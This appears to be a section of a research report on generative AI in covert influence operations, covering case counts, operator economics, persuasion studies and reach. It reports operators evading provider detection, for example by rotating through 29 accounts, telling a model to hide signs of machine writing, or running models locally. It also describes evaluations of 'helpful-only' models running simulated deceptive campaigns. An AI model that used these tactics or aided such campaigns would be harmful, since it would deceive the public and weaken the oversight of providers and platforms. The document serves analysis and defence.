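Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, compare such referrals to setting aside some fish from the first catch and adding them to the second. They studied problem drug users in England, where the police and probation services refer people to treatment. The lists named 192,551 people. Four statistical models fitted the data equally well, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. For influence operations, an analyst could remove from the recipient's list the cases it was tipped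 off about, although the recipient might have found some of them unaided.

Overlap can also be too high without any tips, because some operations are easier for everyone to find. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) describes the same problem in a 1998 estimate of the web's size, which was based on the overlap between search engines. The engines tended to find the same pages, so the estimate was only a lower bound.

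Comparing lists from two model providers could instead make the estimate too high. Each provider sees only its own customers, so an operation can appear on both lists only if it uses both companies' models. If just one operation did so in the invented example, the estimate would rise to 300. The estimate would also be too high if the overlap missed an operation that the companies had listed under different names. An analyst comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists therefore couldn't be sure whether the estimate was too high or too low.

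The estimate leaves out operations that no observer could catch. Suppose that, besides the 60 operations in the example, another 40 run models on their own machines and contact people only in private messages. The formula would still give 60. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, showed that running the models this way is technically feasible. Models small enough for ordinary hardware wrote 11,520 replies in the voices of eight political personas, and another locally run model graded them, so no provider needed to see any of it. The experiment tested whether the replies stayed in character, so it provides no evidence of how many operators work this way. Comparing lists can't provide that evidence either because, as Binette and Steorts explain, data about observed cases can't be used to test an assumption about how they relate to the cases that every observer missed.

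No published study appears to have used this method to estimate the number of influence operations, though there are a few near precedents. *Risky Business* (2019) notes that researchers had used it to estimate the size of botnets. *Studying Fake News via Network Analysis* (2018) proposed a similar calculation for the number of people who receive a false story, but warned that two searches of linked social media data may not be independent. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) compared its own list of accounts with Twitter's, but it did so to evaluate a new detection method, and so assumed that Twitter had found every account in the campaigns it studied. To make an overlap estimate, an analyst would need companies to publish how each case began, so that the analyst could separate tips from independent discoveries.

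### When a search finds nothing

Finding no cases is also evidence about how common AI use is, provided that the search could have found some. Suppose an analyst examines a random sample of 60 operations and finds AI use in none. If a share p of all operations used AI, and the analyst always noticed it, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%, so the 95% upper bound on the share of operations using AI is roughly 5%. The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of operations examined.

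If the analyst had an even chance of noticing each case, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p/2)⁶⁰, and the bound would rise to nearly 10%. With a one-in-20 chance of noticing each case, the bound would be 97%, and the search would rule out almost nothing. Mandiant's failure to find AI-written text in 2023 was weak evidence for the same reason.

An analyst can measure their chance of noticing AI-written posts with a blind test. Colleagues would mix AI-written posts in the style of known operations with posts written by people, and the analyst would try to find the AI-written ones. The result would probably overstate how often the analyst notices such posts in ordinary work, since people search harder when they know there may be something to find.

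The bound also requires a random sample, but investigators can examine only operations that someone has caught. If operators who use AI well are harder to catch, the sample will contain too few of them. And 60 operations are not 60 independent pieces of evidence if the same few firms ran most of them.

### What the detection explanation can claim

Either widespread hidden use or no use at all would explain a lack of visible cases. Suppose that half of all operations used AI and that an investigator had a 1% chance of noticing each one that did. A search of 60 operations would still find no AI use 74% of the time, compared with 100% of the time if nobody used AI. An analyst who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should be only 57% confident after an empty search that nobody was using AI, so a search this weak can neither refute nor support the explanation that use is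 widespread but hidden.

The claim that the record is incomplete is well supported, especially for private conversations and locally run models. CopyCop and the Chinese police-linked operation show that some operators work where providers can't see them, but we can't tell from these two cases how many others do.

A claim that most AI use is hidden needs its own evidence. The best source would be operations that investigators caught for reasons unrelated to AI, such as suspicious logins or a leaked contract. If investigators could obtain the operators' internal records, they could count how many had used a model, even when the posts showed no sign of it. This sample would still miss operators who were never caught, but it would not over-represent those whose AI use was visible.

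## Testing whether operators lack the skill or the need

Undetected cases can't explain why the operations that investigators do catch so often use AI badly. The skill-and-cost explanation can. It rests on four premises:

1. Using AI well takes skill.
2. Many operators lack that skill.
3. Their employers reward volume more than effect.
4. Human labour and copied material are already cheap.

Under these premises, an operator could either do without AI or use it to produce more of the same mediocre work. AI use is now common, so the second outcome is the main one to explain.

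### Access without skill

Getting a model to write a political comment takes almost no skill, but making a hundred comments pass as the opinions of a hundred real people takes much more. The operator has to know how those people talk, keep each invented person consistent, and notice mistakes that a native speaker would spot.

One of the "cyber special operations" that OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement shows that operators can have the tools but lack the skill. In mid-October 2025 the ChatGPT user who polished the operations' status reports asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and has since become prime minister. The plan was somewhat subtle. It proposed sending Japanese politicians complaints from fake foreign residents, and stirring up anger about US tariffs to distract people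 from relations with China. ChatGPT refused to help, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a report on what was clearly the same campaign.

The operators executed the campaign clumsily. They launched a Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", and in November accounts posting the same memes switched to a more idiomatic version. None of the campaign's YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views. The most-viewed meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site, had 108 views.

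These operators had AI tools. One monthly report claimed that teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and one Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. A competent model could probably have corrected the hashtag if asked. But awkward Japanese was probably not the main reason so few people saw the posts. Many of the accounts were new, and platforms removed almost 200 of them within days, by the user's own count.

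Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* (2025) reports a similar combination of wide use and poor results. All nine of the ongoing influence operations it examined, including some that Graphika linked to Russia and China, had increasingly adopted generative AI. Much of the output was poor and drew little engagement. It included unconvincing synthetic newsreaders, clumsy translations, and fake news sites that published the operators' instructions to the model. Graphika happened to be following these operations, so they aren't a random sample, and operators with more polished AI content may have escaped notice. Even so, a lack of skill clearly didn't stop these nine from using AI, though it seems to have lowered the quality of what they made with it.

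Other operators are skilled. The advantage of the Iranians behind Bogus Bylines came from knowing what editors wanted and asking the model for it, rather than from any special technology.

### What employers reward

Operators have little reason to learn such techniques if nobody rewards better content. The most detailed evidence about rewards comes from leaked internal documents of the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that helped run Doppelganger, one of the operations in OpenAI's first report. Several European news organisations obtained the documents in 2024. According to the investigative outlet VSquare and its partners, the firm claimed to have produced almost 34 million comments and nearly 40,000 other pieces of content in the first four months of that year.

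That would be about 280,000 comments a day. A hundred people writing six comments an hour for eight hours would produce 4,800. Either the firm inflated its figures, or software generated or repeated nearly all the comments. Either way, the firm could report an impressive number whether or not anyone read the comments.

Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024) that the documents show the firm misled its funders about how much it had achieved. Its staff collected Western reports that exposed Doppelganger and presented them as proof of impact. Rid thought this anxious coverage gave the campaign its biggest boost. A contractor that can report exposure as success has little to gain from writing more convincing articles.

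The documents are good evidence of how one contractor presented its work. They are weaker evidence of what Russian officials believed, since an official may pass on a contractor's figures knowing they are inflated. But the same habit appears elsewhere, for instance in Dark Clark's internal reports.

The Chinese police reports also emphasize quantity, citing more than 100 tactics, over 300 foreign platforms and millions of posts on Chinese networks. According to one draft, 300 operators in the user's province had been working on influence operations, and other updates mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces. But the unit also tracked engagement, which suggests it cared about more than volume. One update recorded that of more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, fewer than 150, or under 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments.

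Other updates claimed that dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. Writing quality may hardly matter for this kind of work. The user described operators posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, and plain-clothes officers putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's family. A better language model would add little to either. Many of the 300 operators may have been doing jobs that a model couldn't do, so their number isn't evidence that the police preferred human writers to AI.

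Commercial firms also sell view counts. Anthropic linked the Turkish election platform for Malaysia to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company. The platform managed about a thousand fake X accounts, and its dashboard let the user choose how many artificial views to send to each target. One request was for a million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account. The firm can deliver the views a customer pays for without persuading any voters.

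Rewarding volume gives operators a reason to adopt AI, because a model can multiply their output at very little cost. Employers who count posts should therefore get large amounts of poor AI content, which is roughly what Graphika found. But rewarding volume doesn't explain why some operators don't use AI at all, so there must be a different incentive. For example, a manager whose budget depends on the size of the team may not want to show that ten people could do the work of a hundred.

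### What a model saves

Micah Musser, who co-wrote the 2023 forecast, estimated the savings in more detail in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). Musser found that a model could save propagandists money even if only about a quarter of its output was usable, and that a highly reliable model could cut the cost of producing content by up to 70%. Training a custom model was unlikely to be worth the cost, even for a state running many large operations a year.

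Those savings apply to content. To see how they affect an operator's whole budget, we can add the cost of distribution:

cost per post = w / (r × p) + c + d.

As in the 2023 forecast's calculation, w is the hourly wage, r is the number of drafts reviewed per hour and p is the share that are usable. Here c is the cost of generating a usable draft, and d is the cost of distributing a post, including buying accounts, replacing banned ones and paying for adverts. For posts written by hand, the number written per hour replaces r × p, and c is zero.

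Suppose a worker earns $10 an hour and writes six posts in that time, so each post costs $1.67. With a model, the same worker reviews 30 drafts an hour and can use three-quarters of them. If generating the drafts costs almost nothing, each usable post costs $0.44, or 73% less. But if distribution adds $3 a post, the total falls only 26%, from $4.67 to $3.44, because writing was just 36% of the original total.

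| Method (invented figures) | Content | Distribution | Total | Saving compared with writing by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand, 6 an hour | $1.67 | $3.00 | $4.67 | – |
| Drafted by a model, reviewed by a person | $0.44 | $3.00 | $3.44 | 26% |
| Copied from elsewhere, 40 an hour | $0.25 | $3.00 | $3.25 | 30% |
| Drafted by a model, with an agent handling most distribution | $0.44 | $1.00 | $1.44 | 69% |

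Copying is the cheapest way to get content in this example, which may help explain why the Burke Institute's operators still relied on it in 2026. But copied text is easier for investigators to match and hard to adapt to a new audience. An operator who needs original or tailored text has to compare the model with a human writer instead.

The last row suggests that agents matter more to the cost argument than better writing does. Even if a model wrote perfect posts for free, the total would fall only to $3. An agent that cut distribution from $3 to $1 would save far more, although no one has published good figures on how much of this work agents can do in practice.

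Little is known about what real operators spend on distribution, but the Rybar case gives some indication. According to OpenAI, a user linked to this Russian network asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for unnamed clients, including paid publications in French-language media. The user also asked it to edit a proposal for election interference, apparently in Africa, that involved local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. Buying 20,000 handwritten posts at $1.67 each would cost less than 6% of that. OpenAI couldn't find activity in Africa that matched the proposals, so the budget is what the network hoped to charge rather than what it spent.

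The same case shows the value of an established account. In one batch of tweets, the most-viewed came from an account with over 600,000 followers and got more than 150,000 views, while the least-viewed came from an account with 827 followers and got 57 views. The two tweets took the same effort to write, but the larger account would take far more time or money to acquire.

The calculation assumes that an operator could have hired people to produce the same content, which is sometimes unrealistic. A small firm may be unable to find affordable writers in 20 languages, and nobody can write thousands of individual replies at once. In such cases AI makes a new kind of operation possible, and comparing the cost per post understates AI's value.

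### A propaganda site before and after AI

The Russian-linked website DCWeekly is direct evidence against the claim that operators don't need AI because they can easily copy existing articles. The site posed as an American news outlet and was connected to the network that investigators call CopyCop. At first it mostly republished other outlets' articles under invented bylines, but in September 2023 its operators began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite source articles instead.

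Wack, Linvill and colleagues (2025, *PNAS Nexus*) compared the site's articles from before and after its operators adopted AI. After the change, the site's daily output more than doubled and it covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, roughly 900 American adults judged articles from both periods and found the AI-assisted ones about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

These operators could already copy material almost for free, so if copying removed the need for AI anywhere, it should have done so here. Instead, they adopted a model and produced much more without making their articles less convincing. They weren't especially careful, and some published articles contained leftover instructions to the model, but clumsy use was good enough for an operator who mainly wanted volume.

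The study follows one site and has no similar site for comparison, so other changes, such as more money or staff at about the same time, could explain part of the increase. The survey is less affected because respondents judged the articles themselves, but the operators may also have chosen different subjects after the switch. Respondents read the articles because researchers asked them to, so their answers can't show how many people would have come across the site on their own. They also can't show whether the articles changed anyone's mind for long.

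The result weakens the claim that operators don't need AI, though the claim may still hold for some of them. With AI, DCWeekly's operators produced more articles and more varied ones, but the articles were no more persuasive than before. An operator whose main problem was finding readers would have gained much less.

### Small operators with large output

Two of Anthropic's cases show how much a small organisation or even one person can now produce. Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Some were original and others were slanted rewrites of real journalists' work.

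The agency used software to request articles from Claude in a fixed format, with exact character limits and three or four links to other pages on the same site, to raise the sites in search results. The articles carried the bylines of invented journalists, about 70 matching X accounts promoted them, and more than 250 other accounts added comments. Claude wrote the articles in the languages needed, but most of this work called for skills that an advertising agency already has, such as building websites and attracting search traffic.

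The automation also caused a mistake that helped investigators. On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Most of the content drew little engagement before Anthropic closed the account.

The operator who rotated through 29 Claude accounts worked alone in Gaibandha, a district of Bangladesh. Each run of the operator's program requested a fixed batch of material, and Anthropic counted enough output for at least 100 runs. The operator then had the text converted into audio and video, and a second script scheduled the videos on YouTube about a month ahead.

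The stories favoured the Awami League, a party that lost power in the 2024 uprising. The operator aimed them at supporters with limited literacy and wanted them simple enough that "even village people understand". Choosing this audience reduced the need for polished writing but didn't guarantee viewers.

Both cases are evidence against the idea that human labour is always a cheap substitute for AI. Without AI, the agency would have needed writers in about 20 languages, and the person in Bangladesh a small production team. Both operators could automate their work with software. Many people can't do that unaided, but they can increasingly use models to do it. The Istanbul company used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to build its dashboards for managing fake accounts. Another operator in Anthropic's report was preparing a course to teach the workflow to others.

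Two unusual cases don't show that most small operators can do this, and in both a person still set up the system and decided what it should produce. The Bangladeshi program could fill a publishing schedule, but it was a fixed script, so a person or a capable agent would have to decide what to do if a platform banned its channel.

### Tests of whether a model can run a campaign

Developers have begun to test whether a model can handle that work itself. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, includes a new test of this kind. The model could act on simulated social media platforms, where moderators and opposing users created obstacles. In one scenario, a user asked it to run a fake grassroots campaign to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate. In the other, it had to find divisions in society and inflame them with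 emotional messages tailored to different groups.

Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" version of Mythos Preview, with less of the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have hidden what it could do. On average it met 59.5% of 70 success criteria in the turnout scenario and 42.1% in the division scenario, compared with 54.4% and 33.7% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview still needed "substantial human direction for most operational steps" and couldn't effectively manage fake personas and networks by itself. Outside evaluators got similar results.

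Anthropic later revised the test. The model now runs a campaign over several simulated weeks, creating or acquiring accounts, posting and tracking the results. The simulation bans some accounts and limits how often the model can post. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 "remained well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation". Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported much higher scores.

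| Helpful-only model | Reducing turnout, out of 32 | Inflaming divisions, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

*Each score is the median of eight attempts at the highest difficulty.*

Mythos 5.1's scores fall in the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2, the higher of its two thresholds for harmful manipulation. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It can also build relationships, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over time without their noticing. The lower threshold, Tier 1, requires only that a model automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors.

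Anthropic called the Tier 2 result inconclusive. Mythos 5.1 scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish clearly between models near the threshold. Another copy of Claude simulated the people Mythos 5.1 tried to influence, so the test also couldn't show whether the model would win the trust of real people.

The second objection matters more for estimates of persuasion than for the skill-and-cost explanation, which depends on whether a model can replace the person who opens accounts, schedules posts and recovers from bans. Results on that question changed substantially between April and September, although the revised scoring prevents a direct comparison. The main uncertainty is how closely the simulated obstacles resemble real ones. For example, a platform's staff can change their defences once they notice a campaign, while a simulation may keep presenting the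 same kinds of problem.

Operators also can't just use the model that Anthropic tested, because the fully trained versions refused both scenarios. They would need another model with similar abilities that doesn't refuse. There is less public evidence about other developers' models. Google DeepMind (2026), which tests its Gemini models for harmful manipulation, said in March that it would next investigate how acting as an agent affects a model's ability to manipulate people.

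### Who should adopt next

If skill and cost hold operators back, agents should change who uses AI. If learning to use a model well costs F upfront and then saves s per post, an operator recovers the cost after F/s posts. In the invented example, a model saves $1.22 a post, so an operator who spends $5,000 learning to use it must publish about 4,100 posts to break even. If an agent that follows plain instructions cuts the upfront cost to $500, about 410 posts are enough.

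Large operators can spread the cost of learning to use AI over many posts, so they could afford it even when AI was hard to use. That fits the Chinese police units' experiments with their own models. A small campaign of 1,000 posts couldn't have justified spending $5,000 on learning, but could easily justify $500. Hired firms can also use what they learn for several clients and keep the money they save. A ministry employee who halves the cost of a post usually keeps none of the savings, and the ministry may lose part of its budget.

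If the explanation is right, small operators and hired firms should be the first of the remaining non-users to adopt AI as agents lower the skill needed. Ministries with secure budgets should follow more slowly. Many newcomers should begin with work that is easy to count, such as batches of comments, because their customers already buy it.

The public record doesn't yet show such a shift. At least two of the five operations in OpenAI's first report involved private firms, STOIC in one and the Social Design Agency in the other, known as Doppelganger. In Anthropic's 2026 report, firms or apparently independent individuals ran four of the nine operations, in France, Turkey, Bangladesh and Kenya. The two shares are nearly the same. Even a large difference would be weak evidence of a shift, because there are so few cases and the two companies chose them for different reasons. The agent campaigns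 reported in 2026 could count for or against the prediction, depending on whether government staff or contractors built them.

A better test would use operations that investigators caught for reasons unrelated to AI, and establish when each one started using AI. The skill-and-cost explanation would gain support if small operators started soon after easy-to-use agents became available, and if hired firms adopted agents sooner than government offices with a similar volume of work. If those offices adopted agents just as quickly despite having no financial reason to, incentives would explain much less than the theory implies. If small operators still didn't use agents once the work required almost no skill or money, something else would have to be stopping them.

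## Testing whether propaganda has too little effect to be worth improving

An operator with a capable model and the skill to use it might still see no point in writing better posts. The effectiveness explanation combines three claims: political messages change few minds, operators lack readers rather than text, and AI adds little to cheap methods that already work. Each claim needs its own test because an operator could have a very persuasive model but no readers, or a large audience that wouldn't care whether the writing improved.

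### How far AI can persuade people in experiments

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared articles written by GPT-3 with six articles on the same subjects that investigators had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Among people who read nothing on a subject, 24.4% agreed with the original article's main claim, for example that Western sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria. Agreement rose to 47.4% among those who read the original article and 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's version. When a person improved GPT-3's instructions and picked the best of its three articles on each subject, agreement reached 52.7%.

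The effects were large partly because most respondents had probably never thought about these claims. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) cites shifts of only about 2–4% from GPT-3 messages on familiar subjects such as gun control. It concludes that language models' main potential at the time was to produce text of roughly human quality cheaply and quickly.

Later experiments tested conversations instead of articles. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved their ratings by about 10.5 points, while a 200-word message by the same model moved them by about 7. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants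 retained 36% to 42% of the original shift.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, although the 2023 forecast had expected it to matter. Filling the conversation with factual claims helped much more, though the claims also became less accurate. The researchers also raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9 by having a second model pick its most persuasive replies, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. An operator banned by commercial providers could therefore still build a persuasive model.

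Views about candidates are harder to change. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), about 2,300 Americans talked with a model before the 2024 presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on voters who opposed the model's candidate were about 10 points. Olejnik concludes from these experiments, in *Weaponising AI for political persuasion*, that a brief chat can persuade people more than professional campaign videos can, though the comparison is only approximate because it relies on separate studies of adverts.

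By 2026 models were more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several groups, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The models moved opinion by about 14 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for randomly recruited online workers. In a separate test with real money, a model increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

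The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they could write. Their replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to a debater's length and speed, the models did no better than coached debaters. An account posing as a citizen on X usually posts short comments, where a model can't use this advantage. But even the restricted models were about twice as persuasive as the random online workers, and a propaganda office is more likely to employ people like those workers than world-champion debaters.

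The effects also faded. In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An operator would probably have to hold the conversations shortly before a vote or repeat them, and it is unclear whether repetition would sustain the effect.

Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied both in 14,779 British adults. Participants counted as having signed a petition only if they entered their name and email address on a real petition website. Conversations with an AI, averaging seven minutes, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches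 that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so propaganda that reaches only sympathisers could still help an operator who wants protests or donations.

These experiments are strong evidence that AI can change people's opinions and get them to take small political actions, but much weaker evidence about the effects of posts from fake accounts.

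### A paid conversation and a passing post

The participants had agreed to take part, and in the comparison with debaters they earned about £12 an hour. Nothing else on the page competed for their attention, and a typical conversation in that study lasted 14 minutes. Someone scrolling through X, by contrast, has to notice a post among many others, then stop and read it. They may look at who wrote it, see a reply that contradicts it, or move on.

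An experiment measures the effect on people who receive the message, but an operator needs to know the average effect on everyone in the target audience:

average effect = share who engage × effect on those who engage.

If a conversation moves opinion by 10 points but only one in 1,000 people in the target audience has it, the average shift across that audience is 0.01 points. The people who do engage may also differ from paid study participants. Someone who argues about politics with a stranger for ten minutes may be more open to persuasion than most people, or may just enjoy arguing more.

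In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues called this a "critical bottleneck" because it was unclear whether people would sustain demanding political conversations outside a survey. The petition study similarly concluded that an operator's main difficulty may be getting people to engage at all, since persuasion techniques differed little in their effect on behaviour.

Covert operators can sometimes overcome this difficulty. The Iranian exile movement's operators got people to talk by impersonating an activist whom those people already knew. But this method depended on one activist's relationships and thousands of posts, so it would be hard to repeat across an electorate.

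### Russian accounts in the 2016 election

There is little evidence about how covert posts affect the people who come across them in ordinary life. One of the most detailed studies looks at a campaign from before generative AI. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds. The users answered questions in April 2016 and again just before the presidential election, so the researchers could test whether those with more of the agency's posts in their feeds had changed their views more.

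Most people had little exposure to the Russian accounts. In the last month of the campaign, the average participant's feed contained about four posts a day from those accounts, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. That average overstates what most participants saw, because 1% of them accounted for 70% of the exposure. The median participant had none that month. People who identified as strong Republicans had about nine times as much exposure as Democrats or independents.

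The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in opinions, polarization or votes. They estimated that exposure changed support for Trump by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so a shift at the top of that range would be about 0.16 points across all adults.

The study was observational, so people whose feeds contained many Russian posts may have differed from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. It also recorded posts that people could have seen, not posts they read. It didn't cover the hacking that accompanied the campaign, or Facebook, where Russian state-sponsored content had a potential audience of 126 million over two years. Because exposure was low, the study is also a poor test of the messages themselves. The agency's Twitter campaign probably changed few votes,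 but the same posts might have had more effect on people who read them.

Eady and colleagues argue that the campaign was also unlikely to matter because the most exposed people already favoured Trump. The petition experiments complicate this argument, since conversations with AI were best at getting sympathisers to act. Eady and colleagues did test for one such effect, by checking whether people abstained, but they didn't measure donations or protests.

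### Changing the subject

Some operators may care less about what people believe than about what they discuss. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University studied 11 false stories about President Zelensky's extravagance, which the Russian operation Storm-1516 spread over a year and a half. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with them about the results.

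Many of the stories contained a word that people had rarely used in connection with Zelensky, such as "Cartier" or "yacht", so the researchers could count how many posts on X mentioned both Zelensky and that word before and after the story appeared. On average, a story made up about 8% of the conversation about Zelensky in the week after its release. Linvill argued that this can influence policymakers, who may take what people are discussing as a sign of what they believe.

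That is a large share for an invented story, but it may not be typical of Storm-1516, because the researchers chose well-documented stories, which people are more likely to have repeated. A count of keywords also includes posts that mock or debunk a story, so the 8% figure doesn't measure how many people in the conversation believed it.

Brookings' *Are concerns about digital disinformation and elections overblown?* (2024) says that a false story about a yacht, spread in part by J.D. Vance, played a critical role in delaying US aid to Ukraine. Brookings doesn't explain how it separated the story's effect from that of existing opposition to aid in Congress, so this is weak evidence that the story affected policy.

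The Clemson study weakens the claim that propaganda achieves nothing but supports the claim that distribution matters more than content. Storm-1516 used influencers to introduce each story to communities ready to believe it. Its websites also published AI-written articles, but a person could easily have thought up the stories.

Audiences can trust influencers in a way they don't trust new fake accounts. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment during the 2024 US elections in which researchers assigned people creators to watch and used quizzes to encourage them to do so. The creators had more influence on participants who rated them as trustworthy and felt connected to them. Participants gave these ratings after watching, so being persuaded could have raised the ratings. When the researchers instead predicted the ratings from what they knew about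 participants beforehand, the results were similar but less precise.

### Multiplying reach by effect

We can combine persuasion and distribution in a simple formula:

people persuaded = posts × real readers per post × share of readers persuaded.

In the earlier invented example, a model cut the total cost of a post from $4.67 to $3.44, so the same budget would pay for about 36% more posts. The table shows that this helps a campaign with few readers only a little.

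| Invented campaign | Posts | Real readers per post | Share persuaded | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts written by hand | 1,000 | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| Posts written by a model, same budget | 1,360 | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.7 |
| The same, but twice as persuasive | 1,360 | 20 | 2 in 10,000 | 5.4 |
| One article in an established outlet | 1 | 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 |
| The same article, but twice as persuasive | 1 | 500,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 100 |

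With cheaper writing, the first campaign persuades less than one extra person. Even that gain assumes that the additional posts reach as many readers as the earlier ones, but an account's followers may read a smaller share of its posts when it publishes more. Doubling the persuasiveness of the text adds about three people for the operator with fake accounts and 50 for the one with access to an established outlet. Better writing therefore helps most when an operator already has an audience.

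*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates the combined effect with more realistic figures. In simulations that included the cost of getting people to talk to a chatbot, persuading one voter cost between $48 and $74, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. A fixed budget would therefore persuade between 1.35 and 2.1 times as many people. The saving is useful but not transformative, though the estimate predates the models that beat the debaters. Finding enough people willing to talk to a chatbot is also difficult, according to the paper, and the cost per voter doesn't capture this limit.

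Good content can also attract readers, so the terms of the formula aren't entirely independent. The editors who published Bogus Bylines' articles had to find them good enough to print. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) describes an Iran-linked campaign whose fake meme accounts on Instagram had roughly 79,400 followers. Meta rated the campaign's reach as "moderate" and its engagement as "meaningful but limited". An operation using AI can therefore build its own audience, though this case doesn't show whether the AI attracted the followers.

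### Operators who already had an audience

Two of Anthropic's cases show what AI adds when an operator already has a way to reach people. One involved Radio Lengo Songo, a Wagner-funded station in the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking user supplied pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts. The user also told Claude to avoid formatting that would make the text look machine-written.

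Anthropic rated the operation Category 4 because the station broadcast this material daily on FM, Telegram channels amplified it and local news outlets carried it. The operators also got their material onto the national broadcaster, offering places on SputnikPro, a Russian training programme for foreign journalists, in return for airtime.

Most of this reach didn't depend on AI, since a presenter could have read human-written talking points on the same frequency. Claude probably helped mainly by letting one coordinator supply a daily programme and manage its staff. Anthropic gives no audience figures or listener surveys, so the rating is evidence that the material could reach a wide public, but not that it changed anyone's opinion of France.

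The other case involved four accounts whose users supplied content to Russian state media. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, used Claude to turn local news, polls and opposition politicians' posts into Russian-language articles. Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the news agency RIA Novosti published them. Other outlets then repeated the stories, so a claim from one source appeared to be independently confirmed. The same user spread false claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025.

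A contractor wrote in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik and for a Telegram channel presented as independent. A third user, employed by a state-owned outlet, had Claude write captions, headlines and voiceover scripts for television, and at least one of these went on air. Russian state media don't hide who owns them, so much of this work is ordinary state propaganda. It becomes part of an influence operation when the operators conceal the source, as they did with the Telegram channel.

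The audiences Anthropic could measure varied. One matching Telegram post had about 2,000 views, while other text appeared in television broadcasts. Anthropic couldn't determine how much of the outlets' output Claude had helped write, so nobody can calculate how much AI added to their total audience.

Both cases support the claim that distribution is the bottleneck, because the audience came from transmitters and established news brands. They also show why operators might want AI even if it is true. These newsrooms had to fill airtime and feeds every day, and Claude let individual staff members produce far more than they could have alone.

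### Fakes that people can make without AI

The claim that AI adds little to older methods is easiest to test with fake images, audio and video. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, examined 78 cases of AI use in elections that *Wired* magazine had collected from around the world that year. Half involved no intent to deceive. For each of the others, they estimated that someone could have produced comparable content without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars by hiring an image editor, video editor or voice actor.

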